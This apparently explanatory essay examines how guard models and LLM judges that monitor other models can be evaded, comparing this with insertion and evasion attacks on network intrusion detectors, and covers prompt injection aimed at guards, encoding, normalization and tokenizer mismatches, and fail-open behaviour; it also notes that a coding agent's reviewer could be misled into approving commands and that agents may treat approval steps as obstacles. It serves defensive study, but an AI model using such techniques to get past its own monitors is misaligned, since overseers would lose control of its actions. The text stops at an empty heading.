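# Attacks on guard models: how language-model monitors and judges are evaded, and which intrusion detection defences carry over

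## What a guard model is and what attacking it means

A guard model is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that inspects the inputs, outputs or actions of another model, called the guarded model, and allows, flags or blocks them. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents use guards to answer narrow questions, such as whether a message asks for help with violence, or whether a command an agent is about to run would delete files its user wants to keep.

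Guards exist because training a model to behave well does not always work. OpenAI trains its main models to respond safely, then puts separate classifiers around them to catch unsafe inputs and outputs. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's announcement of two guard models that anyone can download, calls this defence in depth. The extra layer can use a lot of computing power, and in some of OpenAI's launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total.

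However, a guard reads text written by strangers, and a stranger who knows about the guard can tailor text to it. In the 1990s, designers of software that monitored network traffic for signs of attack found that attackers could also target the monitoring software. Which of their defences suit language models depends on how a guard fails, which in turn depends on its place in the system and what it reads.

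### One request and the places to check it

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to find a supplier's refund terms on the web and email them to a colleague. The assistant's model reads the message, calls a search tool, reads the returned page, drafts an email, calls a mail tool to send it, and reports back to the employee. A guard model can be placed at four points in this process.

An input guard checks material before the guarded model reads it. In the example, it checks both the employee's message and the supplier's web page, which neither the employee nor the company wrote. The web page is where a prompt injection would appear, which is text placed in material a model reads to make the model follow it as an instruction. If the page contained an instruction to attach the company's price list to the email, and the assistant followed it, the employee might never learn why the list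 was attached. An input guard can stop this before the guarded model processes anything, but it has to predict harm from the request or the page alone.

An output guard checks what the guarded model writes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it can catch attacks that look benign in the prompt and turn malicious only in the result. The survey also notes that output checks take more time and computing, because they depend on the model's output and have more data to process. To shorten the wait, Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), built Qwen3Guard to check the reply as the model produces it, and OpenAI sometimes runs its slower guard alongside the conversation, so it can still step in if the guard finds something unsafe.

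The guard can also read the prompt and reply together. A list of quantities and temperatures is harmless after a question about bread but may be dangerous after a different question. The gpt-oss-safeguard models accept single messages, replies or full chats, and newer versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also judge the whole exchange. A guard that reads both the prompt and the reply can still label them separately. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives an example in which the guard marks a question about theft as unsafe and the refusal that follows as safe. An operator then has to decide which label should trigger a block.

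The last place for a guard is just before an agent acts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes such a guard for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When it needs to go outside those limits, a separate agent reads the request and approves or denies it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The reviewer is separate because the working agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether to approve. Anthropic's Claude Code has a guard at the same point in its auto mode. For the employee's email, a guard here would check whether anyone had requested that this attachment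 be sent to this address.

By late 2026 an operator could choose among many ready-made guards. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, describes a three-billion-parameter model that judges text or images against a question the operator writes in plain language. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, from June, has four billion parameters and handles twelve languages. Granite Guardian 4.1 detects risks in any model's prompts and responses, according to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* describes a service that screens prompts, responses and agent interactions for any vendor's model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small guard that scores incoming text for attempts at manipulation.

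### From tokens to a verdict

A language model works on tokens rather than directly on letters. A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. In ordinary use, software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

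A guard can get a verdict out of a single step of this. The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) sets out the method. The guard's input has three parts: an instruction about context and strictness, a yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. The software then ignores every token score except two, the score a for "yes" and the score b for "no", and combines them:

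s = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The result s lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gap between the two scores. If "yes" scores 2 higher than "no", s is about 0.88, and if it scores 1 lower, s is about 0.27. Shieldstral compares s with a threshold of 0.5, so for a question about harm it flags the content whenever "yes" scores higher than "no".

The threshold does not have to be 0.5. At 0.2, the same guard would also flag the second item. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes named settings that give customers this choice. A filter set to "high" reports only content that the service is highly confident is offensive, and one set to "low and above" reports content at any level of confidence. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful material but also stops more harmless material, without changing the guard model itself.

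Other guards, such as the gpt-oss-safeguard models, take a policy and a piece of content and write out their reasoning before giving a classification. A developer can revise the policy without retraining the model, and can read the reasoning to see how the model reached its answer. OpenAI says that this is slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

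Such guards are similar to judges, which are language models that score or compare texts. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) represent a judge as a function R = P(X, C), leaving aside the model's parameters. X is the text or texts to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples), and R is the result. The judge gives a single text an absolute score or label, compares two texts, and ranks three or more. Many judges only grade benchmark answers, but a judge serves as a guard when its score decides what the system allows.

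Every guard makes two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags or blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Developers often report recall, which is one minus the false-negative rate, instead. In practice the two error rates trade off, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says of its own classifier.

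Both rates depend on the material being checked as well as on the guard. NVIDIA estimated false positives by running its guard on three general-purpose image-and-text benchmarks and assuming that everything in them was harmless. The guard flagged 0.1% of the 3,088 items in one benchmark, 3% of the 10,500 in another, and 6% of the 5,188 in the third. The guard was the same each time, so this sixtyfold difference comes entirely from the material.

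False-negative rates vary in the same way. In tests on synthetic cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its user's wishes (a false-negative rate of 9.7%) and 99.3% of actions that followed from a prompt injection (0.7%). The injection figure covers running outside code, leaking secrets and uploading data. When destructive deletion and data tampering are included, the share denied falls to 90.2%, which they attribute mainly to extra misses that were not serious enough to deny. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, which shows that it rarely blocks the agent's work. This does not give a false-positive rate, because some of the denials were presumably right.

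These figures are averages over fixed sets of test cases, but an attacker who finds one kind of input that the guard misses can send that kind every time. Trębacz and colleagues report that, despite the high recall, their automated and human red-teaming found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

### Getting past the guard and getting past the model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training taught it to refuse. An attack on a guard aims to make the guard return the wrong verdict, or none. One can succeed without the other. An output guard may block the reply to a prompt that jailbroke the guarded model, and the model may refuse a prompt that got past the guard.

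The attacker usually needs a single input that both gets past the guard and makes the guarded model comply. If a fraction p of attempts get past the guard, and the model complies with a fraction q of those, the attack succeeds in p × q of attempts. With p at 10% and q at 20%, that is 2%. Because q is the rate among inputs that have already passed the guard, multiplying success rates measured separately for each layer can give the wrong answer. Disguising a request may hide it from the guard but also make it unintelligible to the model, which lowers q. If the guard and the guarded model share training data or a common ancestor, they may fail on the same inputs, and then q could be high. The protection a second layer adds therefore has to be measured on the complete system.

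An attacker using prompt injection faces much the same double task. The injected text has to get past the check on incoming material and then steer the agent into an action that the last guard also approves. Anthropic argues that this is significantly harder than beating either check alone.

There are exceptions. If the guarded model would comply without any trickery, perhaps because its training never covered the subject, the guard is the only obstacle. Sometimes there is no attacker, as when Codex's reviewer has to stop an agent that is merely overeager. And someone who wants to cause false alarms or make the guard unavailable doesn't need to influence the guarded model.

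### Two views of one input

Some notation helps separate the possible failures. Let x be the raw input, which is a message, a file or a web page as it arrives. Before any model processes x, software decodes it, may truncate it, wraps it in a standard format and turns it into tokens. The result is a view of x. The guard and the guarded model may each have their own software for this, so there are two views, vG(x) for the guard and vM(x) for the model.

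The guard returns a verdict g(vG(x)), which is either "allow" or "block". The model acts on vM(x). Let h(vM(x)) equal 1 if that action breaks the operator's policy and 0 if it does not. The system lets harm through when

g(vG(x)) = allow and h(vM(x)) = 1.

The verdict concerns one view and the harm comes from the other. Only x connects them.

The two views can differ, so the guard may be right about what it read and the model may still do harm. Some differences come from input limits. Meta's Prompt Guard reads 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than current models accept, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them all. Other differences are deliberate. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact request, but not the working agent's hidden reasoning. It evaluates only actions for which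 the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, so vG(x) does not exist for anything the agent does inside the sandbox.

A guard can also misjudge text when it has read exactly what the model read. Better training or a different threshold may make such errors rarer, but there is a limit in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model whose possible outputs include every finite string of text. It proves that a computer program can guard such a model without ever blocking a permitted output or passing a forbidden one if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every output, whether it breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a fixed list of words, but not, in general, for a ban on programs that would ever perform a certain operation. A guard that blocks every program forbidden by the second kind of ban must also block infinitely many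 permitted ones. The theorem does not show how often a guard will err on real traffic, which matters more to most operators.

An attacker can also include text that steers the guard, which is prompt injection with the guard as its target. The judge's formula R = P(X, C) lists the material X and the criteria C separately, but a language model receives them as one sequence of tokens. The guard can therefore follow words in X as though they belonged to C. Strictly speaking, this is another way to get a wrong verdict from a guard that sees the material correctly. It deserves separate treatment because the guard may be safer if it reads less of the material, whereas other misjudgments call for better judgment.

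Finally, the guard may return no verdict because it has crashed, timed out or received more work than it can handle. The function g is then undefined for this x, and the system falls back on a default, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. A fail-open system then lets everything through, and a fail-closed system blocks everything. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the working agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

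### The older version of the problem

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic for signs of attack on the machines receiving it. Traffic travels in packets, small blocks of data that the receiving machine reassembles. The detector typically copies each packet, reconstructs the data the packets carry, and searches it for patterns associated with known attacks. Like a guard model, it checks material meant for another system.

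*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes intrusion detectors using the Common Intrusion Detection Framework, which divides a detector into four components. Each component has a counterpart in a guarded language-model system.

| Component | In a network detector | In a guarded language-model system | What an attack on it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event generator | Captures and decodes packets | Software that passes prompts, replies and tool calls to the guard and produces its view | The guard works from missing or false data |
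| Analysis engine | Searches events for signs of attack | The guard model or judge, with its policy and threshold | Harmful material passes, or harmless material looks harmful |
| Storage | Keeps security records for later use | Logs of conversations, actions and verdicts | Records of the attack never appear, or change afterwards |
| Countermeasure | Closes connections or changes router filters | Code that blocks a reply, denies an action, ends a session or calls a person | The attack continues, or the system acts against legitimate users |

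The division is useful because people who talk about "the guard" tend to mean only the analysis engine. A company can retrain its guard model without fixing the faulty software in front of it. Storage and countermeasures are also easy to overlook. Codex stores transcripts of its review sessions by default, so that users can study past traffic before they change the policy. As a countermeasure, it interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. Ptacek and Newsham warned that intruders can trigger countermeasures against legitimate use, so automatic rules like this one do harm whenever the analysis behind them is wrong.

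They also wrote that a smart intruder who realised a network had a detector would probably attack it first, either disabling it or forcing it to give false information. They distinguished attacks on a detector's accuracy, which produce false positives or false negatives, from attacks on its availability, which stop it from working. In the notation above, differing views and wrong verdicts are failures of accuracy, and a missing verdict is a failure of availability.

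The parallel with intrusion detection is not exact. The detectors of 1998 watched traffic but could not control it, so they inherently failed open, and an attacker who crashed one could continue unmonitored. A guard model often sits in the path of the request, so its operator can choose what happens when it stops. However, a guard model can be steered by the text it reads. This has no close equivalent in programs that search packets for a fixed pattern, because they don't take instructions from the packets, so the older literature will probably help least with this kind of attack.

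It should help most where the views differ. A network detector has to predict what another machine will do with a packet, usually without knowing that machine's software, memory or exact place on the network. Ptacek and Newsham showed that an attacker can exploit differences in how the detector and the target handle data, through insertion, where the detector accepts data that the target rejects, and evasion, where the detector rejects data that the target accepts.

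## How network intrusion detectors came to see different traffic from their targets

The mismatches behind insertion and evasion often arise during reassembly, which happens at two levels. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the data in each connection by position because packets may arrive out of order. The receiving machine uses these numbers to sort the packets, joins their contents and hands the result to a program such as a web server. IP, the protocol beneath TCP, can also split a packet into fragments if it is too large for the next link, and the receiving machine has to join the fragments first.

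The detector repeats this work for every connection it monitors. It is passive, so it doesn't slow the network down, and the other machines don't have to interact with it. However, it has no practical way to request another copy of a packet it misses, whereas the sender resends packets that the target misses.

Ptacek and Newsham argued that even when a detector captures every packet, the traffic alone does not contain enough information to tell what the target will do with it. The detector captures the same packet whether the target processes it or has run out of memory and is discarding everything that arrives. The same is true of a packet with a wrong checksum (a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data), which most machines drop but some old ones accept.

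Vern Paxson, then building a detector called Bro at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described several of the same attacks at about the same time. Paxson (1997) knew of no earlier discussion of attacks meant to subvert a network detector, apart from the general problem of keeping up with heavy traffic. He sorted these attacks into overload, crash and subterfuge. In a subterfuge attack, the detector keeps running but interprets the traffic differently from the target.

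### Insertion and evasion

Ptacek and Newsham illustrated the two ways of deceiving a detector with a well-known attack on a flawed web program called phf. A detector could spot this attack by searching web requests for "phf". In an insertion attack, the attacker sends the request one character at a time and mixes in extra packets that the detector accepts but the target discards. The target reassembles a request for "phf", but the detector reassembles "pleasedontdetectthisforme", in which other letters separate the p, h and f, so its search finds nothing.

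In Ptacek and Newsham's evasion example, the target receives the full request, "GET /cgi-bin/phf?", while the detector rejects some of the packets and sees only "GET /gin/f". They considered evasion the easiest attack to exploit and the most damaging, because an entire session can pass in packets that the detector rejects. Insertion weaknesses were the most common in the products they tested. They cautioned that attackers can rarely add or remove single letters this neatly. In practice, the attacks tend to disrupt reassembly, before the detector searches for patterns.

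Insertion uses packets that the detector accepts but the target rejects, and evasion uses packets that the target accepts but the detector rejects. Making the detector stricter removes some opportunities for insertion, but every packet it newly rejects that the target accepts becomes an opportunity for evasion. Loosening the detector's rules has the opposite effect. To prevent both attacks, the detector must accept exactly the same packets as the target.

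A detector usually protects many machines, each with its own T. If one machine accepts packets with a certain flaw and another drops them, any single rule for those packets will be wrong for one of the two. The detector would need a rule for each machine and would have to apply the right one to each packet.

Even when the detector and the target accept the same packets (D = T), they can assemble them differently if the packets overlap, meaning that two of them carry data for the same part of the stream. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, point out that the 1998 definitions treat each packet as either wholly accepted or wholly dropped. In their example, the target assembles "ATTACK" from two overlapping pieces while the detector assembles "AT00CK". They therefore define the attacks by their result. An evasion puts harmful data in the target's version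 but not the detector's, and an insertion does the reverse. By this definition the "pleasedontdetectthisforme" request is an evasion, although the attacker carried it out by inserting letters.

### What the detector would need to know

Some mismatches are mistakes that a detector's developers can fix, such as failing to verify checksums. Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous when the detector cannot reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They identified nine such ambiguities and said the list was not exhaustive.

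| What the packet alone leaves open | Information that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the packet will use up its permitted number of hops before it reaches the target | Network topology |
| Whether the packet is too large for a later link to carry without splitting it | Network topology |
| Whether the target drops packets whose sender specified their route | Target's configuration |
| How long the target keeps an incomplete set of fragments | Target's operating system |
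| Which data the target keeps when fragments overlap | Target's operating system |
| Whether the target accepts TCP packets with certain options | Target's operating system |
| Whether the target drops packets with old timestamps | Target's operating system |
| Which data the target keeps when TCP packets conflict | Target's operating system |
| Whether the target checks the sequence number on a message that ends the connection abruptly | Target's operating system |

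Six of the nine depend on the operating system, and systems differed in no simple pattern. When packets overlapped, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first. Solaris 2.6 did the same for IP fragments, but for TCP packets it sometimes kept the newer data. A detector therefore needed information about how each system behaved at each level of reassembly. Even with complete information about the software, it could not detect that a target had just run out of memory.

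### The 1998 tests

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products of the time: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR). They sent the phf request to a target machine in 27 ways and recorded whether each product reported an attack. The target ran FreeBSD 2.2 and, in nearly every test, printed whatever data reached it. That output served as a control, showing whether there had been an attack to report. Two of the tests sent the request in an ordinary form, and all four products detected it.

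All four products had serious failures in the other tests, the most basic of which involved fragments. Seven tests delivered the request in fragments, and no product reported an attack in any of those it took, even when the fragments arrived complete and in order. NFR could reassemble fragments, but it did not find patterns in TCP data that had arrived in them.

The results also show the strictness dilemma. Three tests used invalid packets that the target would discard. RealSecure and NFR accepted all three kinds, while SessionWall-3, the strictest product, accepted none. Another test placed the attack in the opening packet of a connection, where data is unusual but legal, and the target accepted it. RealSecure and NFR reported this attack, but SessionWall-3 missed it. NetRanger made both kinds of error, accepting packets with a bad TCP checksum and missing the attack in the opening packet.

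The comparison between products is rough. NFR was a beta version of a general monitoring engine that users could turn into an intrusion detector. NetRanger required its own hardware, so Ptacek and Newsham had to test another organisation's copy over the internet and could not run every test. They warned against treating the number of failures as a score, because a single bug could cause many failures. Still, several of the conditions that caused failures also occur in normal traffic, and Ptacek and Newsham concluded that vendors had barely tested their products in depth.

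### Which mismatches better engineering can fix

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, gave three reasons why a detector can see different traffic from its target. First, it may lack code for something the protocol allows, such as fragmented packets or fragments that arrive out of order. Second, it may lack information about the target's software. Different systems can handle the same packets differently, and protocol specifications don't always settle which handling is correct, particularly for rare conditions and errors. Third, it may lack information about the network between itself and the target, which determines whether a packet arrives.

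Careful engineering can in principle fix incomplete analysis. Handley and colleagues call the other two problems "more fundamental", because adding code to the detector doesn't supply the missing facts about the target or the network. Similarly, developers can fix some of a guard model's faults within the guard itself, but fixing others requires information about the guarded model.

Their main example combines the two fundamental problems. A detector captures two versions of each letter in a four-letter word: n or r, i or o, c or o, e or t. The target may keep the first version it receives or the second, depending on its software. Some packets may also never reach the target. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. If the detector is ten hops from the sender and the target is eighteen, a packet that can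 travel only twelve hops reaches the detector but not the target. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible words, including "nice" and "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix machines. Each additional uncertain letter doubles the number of possible words.

Handley and colleagues note that an attacker can probe a target to learn how it behaves, sometimes in ways that are very hard to detect, so the attacker may be able to find out which word the target will read. They consider it prudent to assume that the attacker can also read or work out the detector's code. Such an attacker can choose traffic that the detector will misread, whatever algorithm it uses. The paper concludes that unless designers deal with all three sources, attackers will eventually be able to evade passive monitoring completely. It proposes a normalizer, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites ambiguous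 packets before they reach the detector or the target.

### Losing track of a session

A detector has to keep a record of each connection, including the sequence number it expects next. State desynchronization occurs when this record no longer matches the target's. Ptacek and Newsham found that a desynchronized detector often reconstructs nothing more from the connection, because it discards valid data as out of place.

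A detector can go wrong as soon as a connection opens. A TCP connection starts with a handshake, three packets that set the starting sequence numbers. A detector that requires a handshake will ignore any connection whose handshake it missed. One that starts its record from the first data it captures can start from forged data. In the 1998 tests, random data sent before the real connection caused RealSecure and NetRanger to miss the attack that followed.

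Detectors and targets both have limited memory, so both discard incomplete sets of fragments after a timeout. If the detector discards them sooner than the target, it misses a packet that the target goes on to assemble. If it keeps them longer, it may assemble a packet that the target has already abandoned. TCP connections raise a similar problem, because they can stay open indefinitely without carrying data, and a detector cannot track every silent connection forever. An attacker can wait until the detector stops tracking the connection and then continue. Ptacek and Newsham say this had become known as the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which Robert Redford gets past an alarm system in a similar way.

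Detectors also have trouble telling when a connection has ended. Either side can end a connection abruptly by sending a reset message, but the network may lose the message or the other side may reject it. A detector that deletes its record of the connection after capturing a reset that never took effect can no longer interpret the traffic that follows, but if it keeps the record after every reset, records of dead connections accumulate. Handley and colleagues conclude that the detector can safely delete the record only after the reset's intended recipient shows that it has closed the connection.

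Bro used similar evidence to decide when it could delete data. *Bro*, a 1999 paper on the system, assumes that an attacker controls only one end of a connection, so the detector can trust what the other end sends. Once the target acknowledges data up to a certain point, it will not accept a different version of that data later, and the detector can safely discard its copy. This works only if the detector captures traffic in both directions. At a site with several internet links, the target's replies may leave by a route the detector does not monitor, so it does not see the acknowledgements.

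A detector that starts up while connections are already open has an additional problem, known as a cold start. It has missed the handshakes, and some of the information in them never appears again. For example, each machine tells the other how much data it is ready to receive, and it discards anything beyond that limit. The number in the packet, w, has only 16 bits, which would cap the limit at 64 kilobytes. To allow larger amounts, the two machines can agree in the handshake on a scaling number s, and the real limit is then

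W = w × 2^s

If w is 1,000, the limit is 1,000 bytes when s is 0 and 128,000 bytes when s is 7. After a cold start the detector can read w but not s, so it can't tell whether the target will keep a packet that falls between the two limits. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer s from the later traffic.

Cold starts are also fairly common. Operators restart detectors to load new settings or recover leaked memory, and an attacker may be able to force a restart by exploiting a bug. An attacker can also keep a connection open long enough that it will probably outlast a routine restart.

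### Why odd traffic is a poor alarm

Most of these attacks need very strange packets, so a detector could raise an alarm whenever such packets appear. Ptacek and Newsham thought this was better than nothing, and that a connection made up entirely of overlapping packets was almost certainly an attack. But they did not think it was a good enough design for a detector, because the alarm would show only that someone was attacking a certain machine, not how.

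A more serious objection is that harmless traffic is often odd too. *Bro* lists oddities that the detector, which had been running continuously since April 1996, recorded in traffic that was not part of any attack. Some machines acknowledged data that nobody had sent. Others sent data and then sent a different version under the same sequence numbers. Some fragments overlapped but contained different data where they did. Faulty software caused pairs of machines to exchange storms of 10,000 closing or reset messages.

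Several of these look just like the attacks described above. Correct TCP software always resends the same data, so Bro compared each retransmission with the original and raised an event when they differed. The cause could be an attack, faulty TCP software or damage that the checksum missed, and Bro could not reliably tell which.

High traffic volume makes this worse. During one busy hour in January 1999, the network that Bro monitored carried 11,900 packets a second, or about 43 million in total. An oddity that affected one packet in a million would have appeared about 43 times in that hour.

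### What had changed by 2012 and 2025

Vendors had had fourteen years to respond when Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) reviewed the field in *Evasion Techniques* and tested three recent systems: the open-source detector Snort and two commercial products from Fortinet and ZyXEL, which they anonymised in the results. They first confirmed that each system detected a set of known attacks, then disguised the attacks with publicly available tools and tried again.

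The systems had become much better at handling misleading packets. One tool manipulated traffic in 20 ways, including bad checksums, false retransmissions and packets that expired before reaching the target. All three systems handled 18 of these. Snort tracked the state of each connection and ignored packets that the target would drop. The commercial systems rewrote or discarded suspicious packets, much as Handley and colleagues had proposed.

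Both manipulations that still worked relied on cutting the data into small pieces. Snort failed at ordinary reassembly, the kind of problem that diligent engineering was supposed to fix. Cheng and colleagues added print statements to Snort's code to find the cause. When the pieces were small enough, Snort passed only 269 bytes of reassembled data to its search engine, compared with 484 bytes when they were slightly larger. The shorter stretch lacked two of the four items that the detection rule required, so Snort reported nothing.

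Disguising the content itself also worked. An attacker can often write a request in several forms that mean the same thing to the target, such as by replacing letters with numeric codes. The two commercial systems recognised web requests under all nine disguises that one tool applied, but every disguise changed Snort's alerts, usually reducing their number. Four of five disguises for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web request, defeated all three systems. Disguising the machine code that an attack tries to run on the target defeated two of the three.

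Imitating the target more closely helped detectors recognize disguised code. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran suspicious code in a processor emulator to see what it did, and detected 24 of 28 disguised samples. They warned that such emulation can be slow, which matters for a detector that has to keep up with live traffic.

The detectors' good results on overlapping data in 2012 came from tests of one tool's manipulations, and a detector that handles those may still fail on others. Aubard and colleagues tested all nine ways in which two pieces of data can overlap, such as covering the same range or one falling inside the other. They sent each kind of overlap to recent versions of four families of operating systems (Windows, Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD with OpenBSD), which gave 36 cases for each protocol. They then counted how often three widely used detectors, including Zeek,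 the current version of Bro, assembled the data differently from the target.

| Detector | IPv4 mismatches (of 36) | IPv6 mismatches (of 36) | TCP mismatches (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Suricata | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Zeek | 9 | 28 | 11 |

Snort and Suricata did better partly because operators can tell them which operating system each target runs, whereas Zeek applies one policy to every machine and offers optional alerts about overlaps. Snort's mismatches in IP fragments let an attacker insert false content into the detector's version of the traffic, but not hide an attack from it. A low count of mismatches is only partly reassuring, because an attacker needs just one that suits the target.

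Snort and Suricata based their models of target behaviour on studies published in 2005 and 2007. Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle some overlapping IPv4 fragments, so even a detector that had copied the published behaviour perfectly would no longer match them. Aubard and colleagues recommend that developers keep checking their detectors against current systems. As far as they knew, nobody had checked whether detectors and operating systems handled overlaps the same way since Ptacek and Newsham raised the issue in 1998.

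*Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) notes that some recently catalogued flaws of this kind, which let attackers desynchronize a detector from its target, are rated high or critical in severity.

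## Where a guard model and the model it guards can read different inputs

By the time text reaches a language model, the operating system has already reassembled the packets, so disputes over fragments and sequence numbers no longer matter. But software still has to turn the bytes into tokens, and it does this in several steps. Let D decode the bytes into characters, N standardise the characters, W wrap them in a chat format, T cut the result into tokens, and L drop whatever exceeds the length limit. The guarded model's view of an input x is then

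vM(x) = L(T(W(N(D(x)))))

The guard and the model it guards may use versions of each step written by different companies. If all five steps match, the two views match for every input. If one step differs, the views still agree on most ordinary text and diverge only on inputs that the two versions treat differently, so an operator can run the system for months without noticing the mismatch.

Some steps also discard information. Suppose the guard's software turns two inputs, x and x′, into the same view, while the guarded model's software keeps them distinct. If acting on x would break the policy and acting on x′ would not, the guard must be wrong about one of them, because it returns the same verdict for both. Retraining the guard model can't fix this, because the software removes the difference before the input reaches that model.

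### From bytes to characters

Suppose the employee from the earlier example asks for the refund terms of a supplier called Café Lumen. The employee's laptop sends the message as bytes, and a character encoding determines which bytes stand for which letters. The letter é takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, and one byte in Windows-1252, an older encoding. A program that reads the UTF-8 bytes as Windows-1252 gets "CafÃ© Lumen".

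WHATWG, the group that maintains the web's encoding standard, warns that security problems arise when the producer and consumer of a text use different encodings or implement the same encoding differently. The second problem is harder to spot because two programs can both use UTF-8 and still handle an invalid byte differently, with one dropping it and the other replacing it with a symbol. This matters little for a typed message if the operator's server decodes the bytes once and passes the same characters to the guard and the model. Files and web pages are riskier because the guard and the model may each open them with their own software.

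Text that looks the same on screen can differ even when it is decoded correctly. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows é either as one character or as a plain e followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* calls the two canonically equivalent and says that programs should always compare them as equal. A program can do so by first converting all text to one form, such as NFC, which combines letters and accents where it can, or NFD, which separates them. Two other forms, NFKC and NFKD, also merge characters that differ mainly in style, which loses information. For example, NFKC turns 10³ into 103.

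Different language models use different forms. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen widely used tokenizers. Ten of them, including those of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o, apply no normalization. The Qwen 3 and Aya tokenizers apply NFC, TokenMonster applies NFD and XGLM applies NFKC. If the employee's keyboard produces é as two characters, a guard with Qwen 3's tokenizer will read the one-character form, while Llama 3.2 will read the two characters. A tokenizer without normalization can have two different tokens that both look like é.

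This difference is harmless in a supplier's name, and a model trained on enough French text has probably encountered both forms. Normalization can easily remove the difference in principle, but the Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalized strings can produce a string that isn't normalized. A program that normalizes a message and an attached file separately, and then joins them, may therefore reintroduce the difference.

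### From characters to tokens

Two tokenizers can split the same text in different places. Llama 3.2's splits a long number into groups of up to three digits, while Qwen 3's gives every digit its own token. Some tokenizers also lose information. The mBERT and XGLM tokenizers reduce tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, and the tokenizer for T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly brackets. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop, so a guard that collapses spaces would have to judge a Python program without that information.

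To measure how much the choice of tokenizer matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, varying only the tokenizer. They gave the models easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", and then changed the text in ways that real users might, with typing errors, missing accents, odd spacing or decorative characters. If A is a model's accuracy on the original questions and A′ its accuracy on the altered ones, the relative drop is

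(A − A′) / A

A fall from 80% to 60% is thus a drop of 0.25. The average drop across all models and alterations was 0.24, ranging from 0.17 with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 0.27 with Mistral AI's Tekken. Decorative Unicode characters caused the largest average drop, 0.53. XGLM's drop on these was only 0.11 because NFKC normalization had already turned most of them into plain characters. Making the model larger helped little. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion.

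These results show that the tokenizer alone can determine whether a model copes with an unusual spelling, and that a stronger model won't necessarily make up for a poorly suited tokenizer. But the models were small and were answering quiz questions, so the results don't show how often a guard and the model it guards would disagree about real traffic. Altıntaş and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that published tests have found such mismatches in deployed guards. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's card, Meta modified the guard's tokenizer to resist attacks that tamper with spacing or break words into fragments.

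A guard can also take the guarded model's tokens directly. Qwen designed its streaming guard this way and says it works best with models that share Qwen 3's tokenizer. With any other model, the operator has to convert the output back to text and retokenize it as it arrives, which can be awkward when the two tokenizers split words differently. For example, if the guarded model writes "dogs" as "dog" and then "s", but the guard has a single token for "dogs", the guard's software must either wait for the next piece after "dog" or commit to a token it might have to revise.

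### What surrounds the message

A chat model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. A chat template adds markers that show where each part begins and who wrote it. Only some guards read text formatted with such a template.

Qwen's streaming guard applies one classifier to the user's prompt and another to the reply. Only the prompt classifier has a "jailbreak" category. If software put the boundary between prompt and reply in the wrong place, the guard would apply the wrong categories to part of the conversation.

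Prompt Guard, by contrast, takes a bare string with no prompt structure, according to Meta. This makes it easy to install, but the string does not show who wrote it. "Reply only in French" is an ordinary instruction if the operator wrote it and a prompt injection if it came from Café Lumen's website. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate injection label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label because this aim proved too broad to be useful, and the guard now looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The aim was probably too broad partly because whether an instruction is legitimate can depend on who wrote it.

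### Length limits, images and files

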